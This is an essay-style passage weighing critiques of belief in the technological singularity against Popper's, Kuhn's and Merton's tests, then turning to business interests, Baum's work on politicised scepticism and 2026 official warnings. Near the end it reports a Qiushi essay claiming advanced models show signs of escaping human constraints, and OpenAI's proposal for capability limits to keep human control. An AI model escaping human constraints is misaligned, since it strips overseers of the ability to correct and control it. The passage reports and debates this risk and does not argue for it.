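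In *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (2025), the Montreal researchers Leroux and Larivée build on Ganascia's book and apply three tests of what counts as science, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the sociologist Robert Merton.

Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Leroux and Larivée think psychoanalysis fails this test because its defenders treat every case as confirmation, and they say believers in the singularity make the same mistake. Believers present their predictions as truths, but the predictions range from uploading to biotechnology to conscious robots, so almost any advance seems to support one of them. Leroux and Larivée also ask why believers disagree about the year if they are so certain. Floridi likewise calls the belief "irrefutable".

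A prediction that the singularity will come some day cannot be proved wrong, but a forecast with a date can be. The American historian Henry Adams formulated a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on the growth of coal production. According to Fisher and Severini, he later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. That year has passed without this happening, so Adams was wrong. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 can be checked in the same way in three years.

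Floridi jokes that Kurzweil chose 2029 because it falls after his eightieth birthday, and complains that believers prefer dates too distant for them to be around to be proved wrong. But Kurzweil would be only 81 in 2029. Dated forecasts can also be refuted, as Floridi showed when he won his own bet about the Turing test. He admires Metcalfe, who promised to eat his words if his prediction about the internet failed, and who in 1997 put his article through a food processor and drank it.

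Comparing a belief to religion does not show that it cannot be refuted, because religious claims can be testable too. Geraci and Robinson's symposium grew out of a conference in Bedford, England, at the former home of the Panacea Society, a religious sect. The society posted squares of linen, which its prophet had breathed on, to thousands of people who hoped for a cure. They soaked the linen in water, drank the water and reported back.

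Chalmers's prediction of superintelligence "within centuries" is harder to test than Kurzweil's. Nobody alive today will see that period end, and if superintelligence had not arrived by then, a believer could blame a defeater. But the believer would have to name one, such as a war or a ban, and others could check whether it had happened. Researchers can also test parts of the argument much sooner, for example by measuring whether research on AI software brings growing or shrinking returns.

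Leroux and Larivée wrongly report that Kurzweil recently moved his predicted date for the singularity forward to 2030. The news story they cite is about his prediction that people could achieve immortality by 2030, and in his 2024 book he still puts the singularity at about 2045.

Leroux and Larivée's argument from Kuhn is weaker. Kuhn thought that scientists work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until unsolved puzzles pile up and a new paradigm replaces it. Leroux and Larivée say that believers in the singularity imagine a final paradigm, in which robots eventually answer every question and science never needs another revolution. Some believers may think so, but Good's and Chalmers's arguments do not require it, since superintelligent scientists could have revolutions too, perhaps more often than we do.

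Leroux and Larivée also see a contradiction in expecting both a smooth continuation of Moore's law and a sudden break in history. But steady change can have abrupt effects, as in the growth model with an exponent above 1, or in a kettle, where water warms gradually and then boils.

Leroux and Larivée's main claim about AI itself is out of date. Following Ganascia, they say that AI cannot make scientific progress by itself, and that a program that detects cancer in an X-ray only applies medical knowledge that people have given it. Carnegie Endowment (2023) similarly credited AI's discoveries to the scientists who had recast old problems in a form that AI could handle. This was a reasonable description of many discoveries at the time. But Leroux and Larivée's article appeared online in February 2026, and before the end of that year AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed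 to settle. People had chosen the conjectures, but the systems worked out the proofs themselves.

Merton's test of disinterestedness requires scientists to seek knowledge, not personal reward. Leroux and Larivée doubt that believers meet it, and they give a good example of how business interests affect claims about technology. In 2022 the head of Nvidia declared Moore's law dead while presenting new graphics chips. A few days later, the head of Intel said it was still alive. Nvidia had other ways to make chips faster, while Intel wanted investors to believe that it could keep shrinking its components. Each company had a motive for its claim, but only measurements of chips could show which was right. Similarly, when a drug company pays for a trial of its own drug, readers should examine the trial closely, but they cannot conclude from the funding that the drug doesn't work.

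### A "rich-world preoccupation"

Floridi once found belief in the singularity funny, like wearing a tinfoil hat, but by 2022 he considered it irresponsible. He calls it a "rich-world preoccupation" of people who forget the real evils, and says it is immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios while so many lack the basics. He quotes a 2019 report from UNICEF and the World Health Organization, according to which 2.2 billion people had no safely managed drinking water, 4.2 billion no safely managed sanitation and 3 billion no basic handwashing facilities at home. The other evils he names include climate change, war, famine, poverty and financial crises.

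He also proposes better questions about AI, including how to make it environmentally friendly and use it against these evils, how to treat people as ends and never merely as means, and how to share the benefits of automation while society bears the costs. The others are how to prevent AI's predictions from undermining freedom and how to use AI to make us more human.

These tasks are important, but, as Chalmers replied to McDermott and Dennett, that does not make the singularity unimportant. If only the most urgent problem deserved attention, nobody should study rare diseases or most philosophical questions until everyone has clean water.

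Worrying about superintelligence may be a "rich-world preoccupation", but if superintelligent machines cured most diseases or killed everyone, people without clean water would be affected as much as anyone. Floridi can call the subject a distraction only because he is already sure that the singularity will not happen, so the charge depends on his other arguments and adds no support to them.

A more careful version of the charge concerns governments, which have limited time and staff. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence draw regulation towards speculative future systems. Its examples include American reporting rules for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and a British taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, that concentrated on extreme risks. Showing that this was a distraction would require evidence that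 officials would otherwise have spent the time on present harms. Some of the same rules may also help with those harms, because when a company has to show that its model stays within safety limits, regulators learn about the model people are using now as well as its successors.

### Who gains from belief and who gains from doubt

According to Leroux and Larivée, Ganascia compares technology leaders who warn about AI to a *pompier pyromane*, a firefighter who starts fires, because they fund the research they call dangerous. He suggests that they may be attracted by grandiose ideas, want publicity or hope for political influence. Leroux and Larivée add that a false alarm would do these leaders little harm, since everyone is relieved when a predicted disaster does not occur, as with the year 2000 computer bug. However, programmers had spent years correcting software before 2000, so the lack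 of a disaster does not show that those warnings were unfounded.

Tritsch and Mariani describe the business side as an "economics of promises", in which companies encourage the idea that enough money will defeat disease and even death. A company that needs billions of dollars from investors benefits if they expect its product to transform the world. Floridi sensibly says that the last people to ask whether something is possible are those with financial reasons to say yes.

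Companies can also profit from doubt. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum considers what might happen if companies promoted scepticism for their own purposes. He compares this to the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s spread doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with global warming. Baum calls scepticism "politicised" when people express it publicly for some purpose other than understanding the question better.

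In 2018 Baum found only hints of this. Some AI researchers seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation, which was understandable, since the field had lost funding after failing to keep earlier grand promises. Some heads of technology companies, including Eric Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg, were also sceptical, and their companies had an interest in avoiding regulation. But Baum had no proof of their motives, and he considered most of the sceptical writing he examined to be honest debate.

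He thought politicised scepticism could be unusually effective if it developed. Many of the leading experts on AI work for the companies that build it, as if tobacco growers were the main experts on lung cancer. Some of these companies also control what people see online. Scientists cannot settle the question with a simple experiment, the way they can show in a laboratory that carbon dioxide traps heat.

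Baum does not conclude that the sceptics are wrong. He points out that a company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as a polluter might advertise its concern for forests. He also mentions a case that supports Floridi, in which a writer cited the prospect of superintelligence as a reason not to worry about climate change. Baum answers that reducing climate risk is worthwhile even if superintelligence is the greater danger.

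If both belief and doubt can serve a company's interests, we can't tell from its interests which is correct. The investor Marc Andreessen says that some who warn of disaster are chief executives who want regulation to keep out competitors, but he makes money from AI companies himself. We can't tell from a person's temperament either. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, attributed his worry about AI partly to being "mildly depressed".

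Fisher and Severini think that both sides rely on assumptions about history that technical knowledge of AI cannot settle. Believers often assume that exponential growth will continue, while many sceptics assume that growth always follows an S-curve. One of these sceptics is Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent. Modis had called his forecast notional, but fitting an S-curve can be as misleading as assuming endless growth.

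### Official warnings in 2026

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, November 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, as calling this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

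This is difficult to explain as a Californian religion or as advertising for an American company. An officially atheist party has no obvious reason to borrow from the Book of Revelation, though it may have other motives, such as justifying tighter state control of AI or gaining influence over international rules. The essay is good evidence that the concern has spread well beyond the people Floridi and Ganascia criticised, but weak evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen, since governments also worry about things that never occur.

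On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

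OpenAI resembles Ganascia's firefighter, because it is building the systems it wants to limit. The proposal also makes the company look good by suggesting that its products may soon be dangerously intelligent. But binding limits would restrict what OpenAI could sell, so if the company accepted them, its warnings would be more than publicity. So far OpenAI has only proposed limits, which is much easier than keeping to them.

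The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as uncertain about what comes next as someone choosing between eight equally likely options. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. This dispute is about numbers that other researchers can check, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that people believe in superintelligence regardless of the evidence.

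If the companies agreed on limits and kept to them, their restraint would be what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater. The singularity might then never occur because people who believed it was possible had chosen to prevent it.
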